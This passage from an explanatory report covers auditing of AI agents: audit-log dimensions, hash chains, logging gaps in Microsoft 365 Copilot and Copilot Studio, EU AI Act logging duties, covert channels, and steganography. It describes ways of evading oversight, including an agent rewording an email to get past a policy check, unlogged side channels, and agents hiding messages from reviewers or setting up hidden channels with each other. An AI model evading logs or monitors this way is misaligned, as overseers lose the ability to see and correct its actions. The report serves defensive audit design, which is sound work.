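Defenders of recording everything argue that a complete record is useful because nobody foresees every harmful action. A record can't stop a leak, but the stronger measures all depend on foresight. A designer has to think of the Bcc field before removing it, write a policy before the right approval cards can appear, and label an email irreversible before a queue will hold it. With a complete record, reviewers can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agent was built. After the postmark-mcp leak, for instance, companies that had kept email logs could search them for the extra address, even if they had never written a rule about blind copies.

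Nian and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Auditing means reconstructing an agent's behavior from evidence. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent complied with a policy and who was responsible if it didn't. They don't oppose blocking actions in advance, but they point out that blocked actions still need an explanation and allowed actions still need a trace.

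### Five things an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the verdict (the action complied with the policy or violated it), r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each element depends on a different property of the log, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

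| Dimension | Auditor's question | How a log of emails could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists each email but omits the arguments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the agent that delegated the task |
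| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Designers can easily overlook the need to log every stage of an action, including blocked attempts. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only that version, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary approved email or one that the agent had reworded to get past the check.

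The framework also includes measures for each dimension. For action recoverability, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that each entry preserves. If an agent sends ten emails and the log lists all ten, coverage is 100%. But if each entry has only the sender and time, and an auditor also needs the recipients, body and attachments, fidelity is 40%. A system counts as auditable when seven such measures reach thresholds chosen for that deployment. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, so for now the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a test.

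### One missing field

Consider a log with this entry:

| Time | Agent | Action | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:01 | Sales assistant | Send email | March report | Accepted |

The company has a rule that sales reports may go only to its own staff. The entry is accurate but doesn't show whether the agent obeyed the rule. Nian and colleagues give such cases a third verdict, ⊥, for "undecidable from the record".

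The formal result about missing fields covers rules that a machine can check. Let F be the set of fields a rule requires, and let R(i) be the set of fields an auditor can recover about step i from all the log entries. If F contains a field that is missing from R(i) for every step that bears on the rule, the verdict is ⊥ (undecidable). Here, the missing recipient field also makes every similar rule undecidable, including a limit on the number of recipients or a requirement to copy in the compliance team.

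The proof is short because the definition of a decidable rule already requires every field to be present. That definition is slightly too strict. If a rule forbids emailing strangers and the log has a To column but no Bcc column, a stranger's address in the To column is still enough to show that the agent broke the rule. The auditor needs the Bcc column only when the To addresses are all acceptable, to confirm that the agent complied.

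An auditor can get the missing field from a second log. If the harness stores the message ID that the mail provider returns, the auditor can find the message in the provider's log and read the delivery addresses there. Designers should therefore record shared identifiers even when they seem useless.

Recording every recipient and message body creates another copy of the company's most sensitive mail, and European data protection law requires organizations to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but acknowledge that they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes storing internal identifiers as keyed hashes, fingerprints that only someone with a secret key can calculate. Sensitive text, such as tool-call arguments,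 would go into a separate store with encryption or access controls.

Replacing email addresses with keyed hashes could make some rules impossible to check. An auditor with the key could still check a rule about approved contacts by hashing each contact's address and looking for a match. But they couldn't check a rule about company domains, because the hash of a whole address doesn't reveal its domain. Storing the domain separately would solve this while revealing less than the full address.

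### Where to record

| Place of recording | What the record can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A summary of the work and the agent's stated reasons | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong |
| The harness | Tool calls, arguments, results and approvals | What a tool or script does after the call, and anything that bypasses the harness |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed and network connections opened | The contents of encrypted messages, and effects on other computers |
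| The receiving service | What arrived, such as each delivery address | The user's request, and the agent's actions elsewhere |

The agent's account is useful for finding out what it was trying to do, but it is poor evidence of what it did. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, ordinary code in the harness writes every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness itself must also label the source of each piece of text. In an earlier experiment they cite, a naive check relied on the source information inside a tool's output, and one planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

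A harness log is complete only if every action passes through the harness, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. A command line undermines this, because the harness may record `python3 setup.py` as a single call while the script changes a hundred files. Some tool calls can also go unrecorded. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a recording system for Codex that uses hooks, which are points where the harness notifies other software of an event. Because hooks may not catch every tool pathway, the system also copies the full transcript and uses that copy to reconstruct what happened. It lists any transcript rows it doesn't recognize, so reviewers can see where the record may be incomplete.

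Recording in the operating system would catch the script's file changes. It would reveal much less about an email, because the connection to the mail provider is normally encrypted and the log would show only that the agent's computer had contacted the provider. The provider's own log would show every recipient, including a blind-copied one like postmark-mcp's, but not what the manager asked for. The company also has to trust the provider to keep that log properly.

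Logging in one place is not enough for an agent with a broad set of tools. Comparing logs from several places also helps to find omissions. If the harness log lists one recipient for a message and the provider's log lists two, something between them added an address.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

A receiving service's log can also be incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and read a company's files for a user. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction produces an audit record with an AccessedResources field for the files, emails and other items Copilot accessed to answer.

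On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot's audit log sometimes didn't show that Copilot had read a file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this happened when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file and not link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents without leaving the usual trace. Korman found the problem by accident while testing another product, so ordinary users may also have caused gaps without meaning to.

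Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the audit event did not capture the file's name. On that account, this was a missing-field problem, because an investigator could see that an employee had used Copilot at a certain time but not which file Copilot had read.

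Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on August 17. It declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, because it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". On August 14 it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, had already demonstrated the flaw at a conference in August 2024, so it had existed for at least a year. Nobody has published a count of the affected records.

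After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it, and this time the audit record listed the files. One successful test doesn't show that the audit log now captures every route to a file. A fix also can't repair the old entries, because later analysis can't recover a field that nobody stored and that left no trace elsewhere.

Better records can also expose the company to more demands for documents in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log names the files Copilot consulted, the other side may demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

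Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a different omission, in Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog's researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. They found no entries for four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged: altering how users sign in, changing conversation-logging settings, sharing the agent and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving an audit record of the changes.

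Microsoft fixed the omissions by October 5, 2025, but two of the four events became unreliable again in later tests. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. It is worth copying Datadog's method of performing a known action, checking that the expected entry appears, and repeating the test after updates, because a gap may otherwise go unnoticed. SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) estimates that one standard feed of Microsoft 365 activity covers only about 40% of the audit log by default, with nothing in the data to show that the rest is missing.

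### What a hash chain protects

Even a complete log is poor evidence if someone can quietly change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including the fingerprint of each entry in the calculation of the next. Suppose the log for Ruth's email has three entries:

- e₁: at 17:00, the agent read the March sales figures.
- e₂: at 17:01, the agent emailed the report to Ruth, with a blind copy to a stranger.
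- e₃: at 17:02, the agent told the manager that it had sent the report to Ruth.

The logging software calculates

h₁ = H(start, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃),

where "start" is a fixed value and H is a function such as SHA-256, which also produces the fingerprints on ASU's approval cards.

If an intruder removes the stranger from e₂, the entry no longer matches h₂. The intruder can recalculate h₂, but then h₃ is wrong, because it depends on the old h₂. If the intruder recalculates h₃ as well, the chain looks valid. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the original h₃ that the intruder can't alter, perhaps on another organization's computer. The auditor could also use this copy to detect that someone had deleted e₃. Without the copy, e₁ and e₂ would look like a complete log.

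Digitally signing the entries also protects the log, as long as the intruder doesn't have the signing key. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain, and signed entries that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log doesn't prove that it was unchanged before then. Shah and Kathrotia's security claims also don't cover an operator who can rewrite the log store, which matters if the company running the agent is under investigation. They describe another system, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish fingerprints of its log on a public ledger, where the company couldn't later replace them.

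None of this proves that the log contains every event. If the harness never recorded the email, it would link e₁ directly to e₃, and the chain would pass every check. If the harness recorded the email without its Bcc field, the chain would preserve the incomplete entry. A hash chain would not have helped with Copilot's missing file names either, since Copilot's software never recorded them.

Nian and colleagues suggest recording the start and end of each phase of a run, so that an auditor can tell a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. For an email, the harness could write one entry before the call and another after it. A start entry without an end entry would reveal an interruption. An email sent outside the harness would leave neither entry, so the log is complete only if every action goes through the harness.

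### Evidence for the five dimensions

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools that members of the group developed. The first, Agent Audit, examines software without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan didn't measure logging, so it supports their case only indirectly. They argue that a project with basic security weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible.

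The figure of 617 is also not a count of confirmed faults, and only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of Agent Audit produced 680 findings on OpenClaw. Automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

The second tool, AEGIS, is a different system from Aegis OS. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It records the call and the decision in a signed hash chain. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added time is little reason not to keep records. AEGIS also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and stopped all 48 attacks in a set chosen by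 its developers, though that result is weaker evidence of how well it would stop other attacks.

AEGIS also partly answers the objection that audits come too late. The component that writes the record can enforce known rules as it writes, and automated checks can examine new entries as they arrive. Somebody still has to notice harm that no rule covers, and by then Ruth's report may be in a stranger's inbox. The log can't bring the report back, but it can show what leaked and which passwords the company needs to replace.

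The third tool is for cases where logs are missing. It slightly adjusts the word choices of each agent in a group, creating a statistical pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor with access to the verification records can then estimate which agent wrote each part of a final document. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test with every agent's identifier removed, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, which is well above the 4.2% that other methods reached at most, but far too low to assign blame. The method also recovers only authorship, so an auditor can't use it to find out who received an email or whether sending it broke a rule.

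The three tools cover different parts of the problem, and nobody has yet combined them to audit a deployed agent from start to finish. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

### Recording what happens between tool calls

A log of tool calls can show that an agent emailed customer figures outside the company, but not why. Suppose a manager had told the agent at the start never to do this. The mistake occurred several steps before the email, when the harness had the earlier conversation summarized to save space as the run grew longer, and the summary left out the instruction.

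Shah and Kathrotia call such events state transfers, because the harness moves information from one place to another. They identify eight, including reading a tool's output, summarizing earlier text, saving a memory, handing work to another agent and returning to an earlier state. Problems during these transfers can be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which summarization methods preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average.

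Their harness writes a hash-chained record at every transfer. Each record contains the source and sensitivity of the incoming and outgoing information, any approval in force and how often the agent has used it, and the results of any checks. An auditor can trace a forbidden email back through these records to the web page, memory or lost instruction that led to it.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained faults that the researchers had inserted, with 20 runs for each of six types:

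- instructions hidden in material the agent read, with a forged source
- user constraints lost in a summary
- restrictions lost when the harness merged memories
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- data left on the model's server after a rollback
- a helper agent exceeding its permissions or breaking the rules for untrusted data

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
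|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace flagged so many harmless runs because it lacked durable records of approvals, which made approved sensitive actions look suspicious. The fixed checks missed only cases in which a summary dropped a constraint when paraphrasing, and a model that compared the meaning caught most of those. When the researchers removed the fields that link information to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

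The test favors the new design because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the transfers it records, while the other two logs lack the fields needed to detect most of them. The results are good evidence that those fields matter, but not that the design would detect 98% of faults in a real company. Shah and Kathrotia call for wider tests with live models and production systems.

The records take fairly little storage. They averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. Those figures exclude full transcripts, which are stored separately, and screenshots, which could add hundreds of megabytes or more to each run. Writing a record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the transfer types and 82 microseconds for summarization, not counting checks by a model.

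An auditor may have to find one bad step among thousands. Kim and colleagues' LEDGER system groups the records into a graph, so a reviewer can start from an agent's claim and follow links to the files, commands and tests behind it. A language model creates the groups and links and can get them wrong, so the original records stay available for checking. The system makes evidence easier to find, but reviewers may still miss a problem.

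Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unsolved. An attacker could steer the agent toward a side channel that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events. Covert channels are also difficult to audit, because a log may record the exact minute an email was sent without showing that the minute was a signal.

### Logging duties in law

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in areas such as hiring and credit, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

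Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, any input that led to a match and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't list particular fields or require hash chains. A log could therefore contain many events and still omit a field that an investigator needs, although a regulator might then argue that the log didn't serve the article's purposes.

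Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

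These duties don't apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance.

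An assistant that only emails sales reports would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so its designer would have to decide how long to keep the logs. Six months may be too short, because a year passed between Bargury's public demonstration of the Copilot gap and Microsoft's fix. A company that kept only six months of records could not have examined the first half of that year.

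## Can every channel be found and closed? Covert channels in secure operating systems

No one can remove a channel or audit its use without knowing that it exists. Designers of secure operating systems have struggled with this since the 1970s, mainly for military computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. On such a multilevel system, a program that handles secret data must have no way to pass it to a program run by someone with a lower clearance. The usual threat was a Trojan horse, a program that does useful work while secretly serving an attacker. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page poses much the same problem.

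In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls first hearing of covert channels at a meeting about an experimental operating-system kernel. Millen had just proved that the kernel obeyed a standard mathematical model of multilevel security. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, which the lower-level program could detect. The proof was correct, but models of that kind covered access to data and left out such signals.

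### Storage and timing

In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the system stores, and the receiver detects the change. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government handbook, gives an example from UNIX, where the `rmdir` command fails if a directory contains files. Suppose an unclassified program has created a directory for secret files and can't see what is inside. A Trojan horse at the secret level puts a file in the directory to send a 1, or leaves it empty to send a 0. The unclassified program then tries to remove the directory. It reads an error as 1 and success as 0, and if the directory was removed, it creates it again for the next bit.

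An older system, Multics, didn't have this channel because it let users remove directories with files in them. Changing UNIX to match could have broken programs that relied on the error.

In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures the delay. Suppose the two programs share one processor, which can run only one of them at a time, and follow an agreed schedule. At each scheduled moment, the Trojan horse runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0. The receiver also tries to run at that moment and counts a delay as a 1. Other programs competing for the processor cause errors, so this channel is harder to use than the directory. Gligor estimates its maximum rate at 5 to 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of the time.

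### How analysts searched

Analysts described a channel by naming a shared variable, the operations that alter it and the operations that reveal it. A common method was to put these in a table called a shared resource matrix, with M for an operation that modifies a variable and R for one that reads it. This simplified extract uses Gligor's UNIX examples:

| Operation | Whether the directory is empty | Whether the system's table of open files is full |
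|---|---|---|
| Create a file | M | R, M |
| Open a file | | R, M |
| Remove a directory | R | |
| Copy a running program | | M |

A column with both letters is a potential channel. Analysts also had to add indirect reads, because if the system changes y according to the value of x, an operation that reads y can reveal x.

They then discarded the flows that the security policy allowed or that carried nothing useful, and looked for a way to exploit the rest. Copying a running program, for example, changes the table of open files only by increasing the count of programs using each file. This doesn't fill the table, so a sender can't use copying to signal through this channel.

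The search for covert channels was slow and often incomplete. When analysts worked from the manuals of the Secure Xenix system, they missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Searching its source code by hand took two programmer-years. Automatic tools were faster but raised many false alarms. In an analysis of another system, SCOMP, 68 flows failed the automatic check, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Even a perfect search of the source code would miss channels in the hardware.

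A proof can cover channels that nobody has listed. Let w be a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program Y, and let Y(w) be the response that Y receives. Let w/X be the same sequence without any of program X's inputs. X does not interfere with Y when, for every such w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Y sees exactly what it would have seen if X had done nothing. Reviewers need the opposite, which is to be able to tell two runs apart whenever their effects differ. In 1993 no automated tool could prove, for a system of realistic size, that X had no effect on what Y sees.

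### How fast is too fast?

Since designers couldn't close every channel they found, they measured how fast each one could leak. A simple estimate in Gligor's guide is

B = 1 / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T꜀),

where Tₛ is the average time to set a bit, Tᵣ is the average time to read it and prepare for the next, and T꜀ is the time to switch between programs. On one IBM computer, the directory channel needed 13 milliseconds to set a bit, 1,730 to read it and 3 for each switch. That gives 1,749 milliseconds per bit, or about 0.57 bits per second. A channel that worked by filling a table of file records reached about 47.

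The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure computers, first appeared in 1983. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, given the potentially large cost of reducing them. It also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to audit any channel that can exceed 0.1 bits per second.

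These thresholds have a weak basis. Millen points out that the terminals were teletypes, and that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Gligor notes that no specific policy justifies the values of 0.1 and 1, and recommends setting limits according to the data at risk.

In one of Gligor's two examples, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, so an attacker could use the key for most of the session. The channel would have to be limited to about 0.002 bits per second for the leak to take the full eight hours.

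The other system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits. One image is about 2.1 million bits, so even a channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about three and a half minutes to leak it. In an hour an attacker would get fewer than 0.2% of the images. Gligor calls this threat negligible and expects an audit to catch such a long leak. That judgment is reasonable if all the images are about equally valuable, but an attacker who wants one particular image could get it in about three and a half minutes.

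### Eliminate, slow down or audit

Gligor's guide describes three ways to handle a known channel, each with its own costs.

| Method | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Give each secrecy level a fixed share of memory | Some memory may sit unused while another level runs short |
| Eliminate | Let processors run programs from only one level at a time | Processors may sit idle |
| Slow down | Give new programs random identification numbers | Negligible |
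| Slow down | Delay the error that reports a full table | Little in normal use, because such errors are rare |
| Slow down | Randomize the clock that programs can read | 5% to 6% of performance on a VAX computer |
| Slow down | Run extra programs that add noise | A slower system, for a cut of up to about 75% in the leak rate |
| Audit | Log the operations that can carry a signal | The leak still happens, and auditors may misread the log |

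Most systems numbered new programs in order, so a receiver could start two and tell from their numbers whether the sender had started another in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduced that rate to almost nothing.

Auditing works by deterrence, so it needs to identify covert use with certainty. This was difficult because ordinary programs perform the same operations. A program that fails to open a file may be receiving a signal or may just have hit a full table. The same operation can alter or reveal a shared variable, depending on its arguments and the state of the system, so a log may not show which program was the sender. Logs also had no field for the shared variable, and an attacker could use several channels at once to confuse the auditor.

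An auditor who detects a leak generally can't tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. Encrypted data looks like random noise, so the auditor may not be able to tell from the log whether any real information got out. Gligor considers auditing impractical for some timing channels, such as those that use competition between processors for access to memory.

### Proctor and Neumann's objection

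In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) argued that most multilevel systems should have no covert channels. They saw a tolerated channel as a design failure, and wrote that security standards "should not be used as excuses for developing systems with unnecessary flaws". They also rejected the idea that if a channel is too hard for developers to close, it must be too hard for attackers to use.

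Proctor and Neumann thought that a low rate only delays the leak, and they doubted that many security officers cared only about how quickly their data leaked. Suppose a channel carries one bit every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. An attacker who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have the Trojan horse send it repeatedly and accept the more frequent result. After about five hours, the attacker can be 99% sure of the answer.

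They did allow exceptions. For example, an organization can tolerate covert channels if every user has clearance for all the data, or if the information stops being secret before anyone could leak it. Slow leaks may also be acceptable if an organization can price its data and finds that a leak would cost less than preventing it.

They blamed many of the channels on systems that divide shared resources according to current demand. If secret programs are busy, unclassified programs get less processor time and can measure the difference. Proctor and Neumann described three ways to avoid this:

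- Static allocation gives each level a fixed share, even when that share is idle.
- Delayed allocation lets a higher level borrow idle resources from a lower one. When the lower level needs them back, it waits the same time whether or not anyone has borrowed them, so the wait reveals nothing.
- Manual allocation changes the shares only in response to people's actions, such as logging in, through a path that a Trojan horse can't imitate.

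A general-purpose processor has too many shared resources, including memory, internal tables and the connections between components, to manage all of them this way. Proctor and Neumann therefore proposed separate processors for each level, linked by much simpler shared devices. A special disk drive, for instance, would let a secret-level processor read unclassified data without revealing that it had done so. Proctor and Neumann expected little or no loss of efficiency because processors were getting cheaper. A system with hundreds of levels but only a few kinds of clearance could use one processor for each group of levels that the same people were allowed to see.

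They acknowledged that people would have to help move data from a higher level to a lower one, and that the shared disk would sometimes be slow. Nobody had yet built such a disk drive. According to Millen, nobody ever built the system either, "probably because no potential sponsor wanted to give up the comforting cliche" that it was impossible. The objection to speed limits is still convincing, and Gligor's example of the encryption key supports it. But without a working system, nobody knows whether the design would have been practical.

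For years, nobody said publicly whether attackers had used covert channels outside demonstrations. Millen reports that Bob Morris finally answered with a one-word "Yes" at a workshop.

### What verified kernels have achieved

The best results so far come from seL4, a small kernel whose developers use a proof-checking program to show that its code behaves as specified. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* describes a proof, covering the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, that establishes a form of the noninterference condition and rules out storage channels in the kernel. The proof assumes the hardware, compiler, assembly code and startup code are correct, and doesn't cover fine-grained timing.

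Timing is harder because processors store information that programs can't read directly but can detect by its effect on speed. A cache, for example, is fast memory that holds recently used data. A receiver can fill the cache with its own data, let the Trojan horse run, and then time how long each item takes to read again. Slow items show where the Trojan horse's data replaced the receiver's.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) is about a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the larger caches between groups of programs. When it switches from one group to another, it clears the smaller caches and other stored state in the processor core. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that program can't learn anything from how long the clearing took.

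Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that some channels could not be closed on the x86 and Arm processors tested in earlier work, because those processors had no instruction for clearing some of the stored state. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) introduced such an instruction, `fence.t`, for RISC-V, an open processor design. Buckley and colleagues report that the instruction closed all known channels of this kind on the test processor, added 0.4% to the chip's area, and took no longer than clearing the data cache alone.

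Buckley and colleagues also proved that a system has time protection if its hardware meets certain requirements and a secure model of the system tracks which memory addresses each program might touch. They didn't need to know the exact order in which the processor uses those addresses, which manufacturers don't specify. The result covers a single processor core and programs that don't communicate with each other. It doesn't cover physical signals such as temperature and power use.

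The developers still have to prove that seL4 meets those conditions. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reported that this work was in progress. The original approach had broken hundreds of seL4's existing proofs, so the team had switched to one that changes them less. The team's project page, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, calls timing channels the "last, fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems".

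The problem is even harder when programs are allowed to communicate. Suppose a secret program may read an unclassified program's data but may not send anything back. Reading the data changes the cache, and the unclassified program can measure that change. Sison reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory closed this channel but added about 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. The team is now testing hardware that can clear selected parts of the larger cache.

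Designers can therefore eliminate storage channels from a small kernel, provided the proof's assumptions hold. They have effective defences against timing channels on special hardware, but not yet a complete proof, and they can't close every timing channel on ordinary hardware.

### Lessons for agents

Designers can use the matrix method on an agent's tools. Suppose the agent that sends Ruth's report can also read confidential customer data. The designer lists whatever the agent can change and an outsider can observe:

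| What they share | How the agent could alter it | How an outsider could read it |
|---|---|---|
| A public calendar | Book a meeting | Look at the free and busy times |
| A folder that feeds a website | Save or rename a file | Visit the website |
| Support ticket numbers | Open a ticket | Open two tickets and check for a gap |
| Email | Send a message or hold it back | Note whether and when it arrives |

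A designer might complete such a list for a few narrow tools, but not for a command line. The search for covert channels in Secure Xenix took years even though the kernel offered a fixed set of operations.

Recent designs for agents use the older methods of slowing channels down. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that groups requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes and limits their rate. The paper doesn't claim to eliminate covert channels, because an agent can still signal by choosing whether to make a call or which of several legitimate phrasings to use. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination a budget of suspicious bits, which refills over time. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.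 Random delays only weaken a timing channel, so Metere recommends sending messages on a fixed schedule where the channel needs to be closed.

Gligor's advice to set limits by the data at risk also applies here. The rebuilt email tool can leak at most about 530 bits an hour, or 0.15 bits per second. Under the Orange Book guideline, that rate would be acceptable in most settings if someone could audit the channel. But seven emails could carry a 64-bit key, so keeping the key away from the agent would be better than looking for a safe sending rate.

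Following Proctor and Neumann's separation, a designer could use two agents on separate machines. One reads confidential data and has no contact with outsiders, while the other browses the web and holds no secrets. Information can pass from the web agent to the confidential one but not back. This works for research, but not for an agent that has to read confidential figures and then write to a customer. Proctor and Neumann called releasing confidential information to the outside "downgrading", and warned that a Trojan horse could hide other data in whatever a person agreed to release. They still thought a person should perform some critical step, which is sensible for agents too.

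The timing proofs matter less to most agent designers. They are relevant when an agent runs code on a machine it shares with an attacker's program, but an agent that can write free-form emails can leak information much faster through those. The proofs also start from complete isolation, while most agents have to communicate to be useful.

An agent can also choose what to leak more intelligently than a simple Trojan horse could. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on leaked bits therefore doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Two capable agents may share enough knowledge to recognize which fact would do the most damage, and then use the whole channel to send it. A limit on bits still limits the harm if the sender can't make such choices, if sender and receiver have no shared way of picking out the harmful fact, or if the channel's remaining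 capacity is smaller than the information in that fact.

That last condition can be very strict. If a fact is true with probability p, learning whether it is true gives, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For a diagnosis that applies to 1% of patients, this is only 0.08 bits. A channel that can reliably send even one bit can reveal whether a particular patient has it. The satellite images are a better fit for a rate limit, because their value is spread over billions of bits.

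Schroeder de Witt presents an argument without experiments, and part of it predates agents. Proctor and Neumann had already warned about leaks of a single yes-or-no answer, and a programmer could write a Trojan horse to look for the most valuable data. But the programmer had to decide in advance what to look for. An agent could decide after reading the data, so a designer can't assume that a slow channel will carry only unimportant fragments.

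## Can visible text still carry a hidden message? Steganography

In steganography, a reviewer can see every character of a text and still miss the message hidden in it. For example, an agent's choice between "sales rose" and "sales increased" could be a signal to another reader. Covert channels in operating systems, by contrast, depend on things that a reviewer's screen doesn't show, such as timing.

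### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as a problem about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They are in separate cells and can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, so the prisoners need messages that look innocent to him but still convey the plan.

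A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden also changes them or forges new ones. Simmons's warden hoped to trick a prisoner into accepting a false message, so the prisoners also needed a way to check that a message was genuine.

American postal censors in the Second World War acted as active wardens, deleting the X's that lovers put in letters and rephrasing telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", apparently because the exact word mattered.

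Here, the AI agent is the sender, anyone who can read its output may be the receiver, and the reviewer is the warden. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments showing that some current agents can set up hidden channels with each other.

### Cachin's limit on detection

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a statistical test. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and Q the distribution of messages that carry something hidden. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy,

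D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible message x. D is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The warden can make two mistakes. Let α be the probability of a false alarm about an ordinary message, and β the probability of missing a hidden one. For any method of detection,

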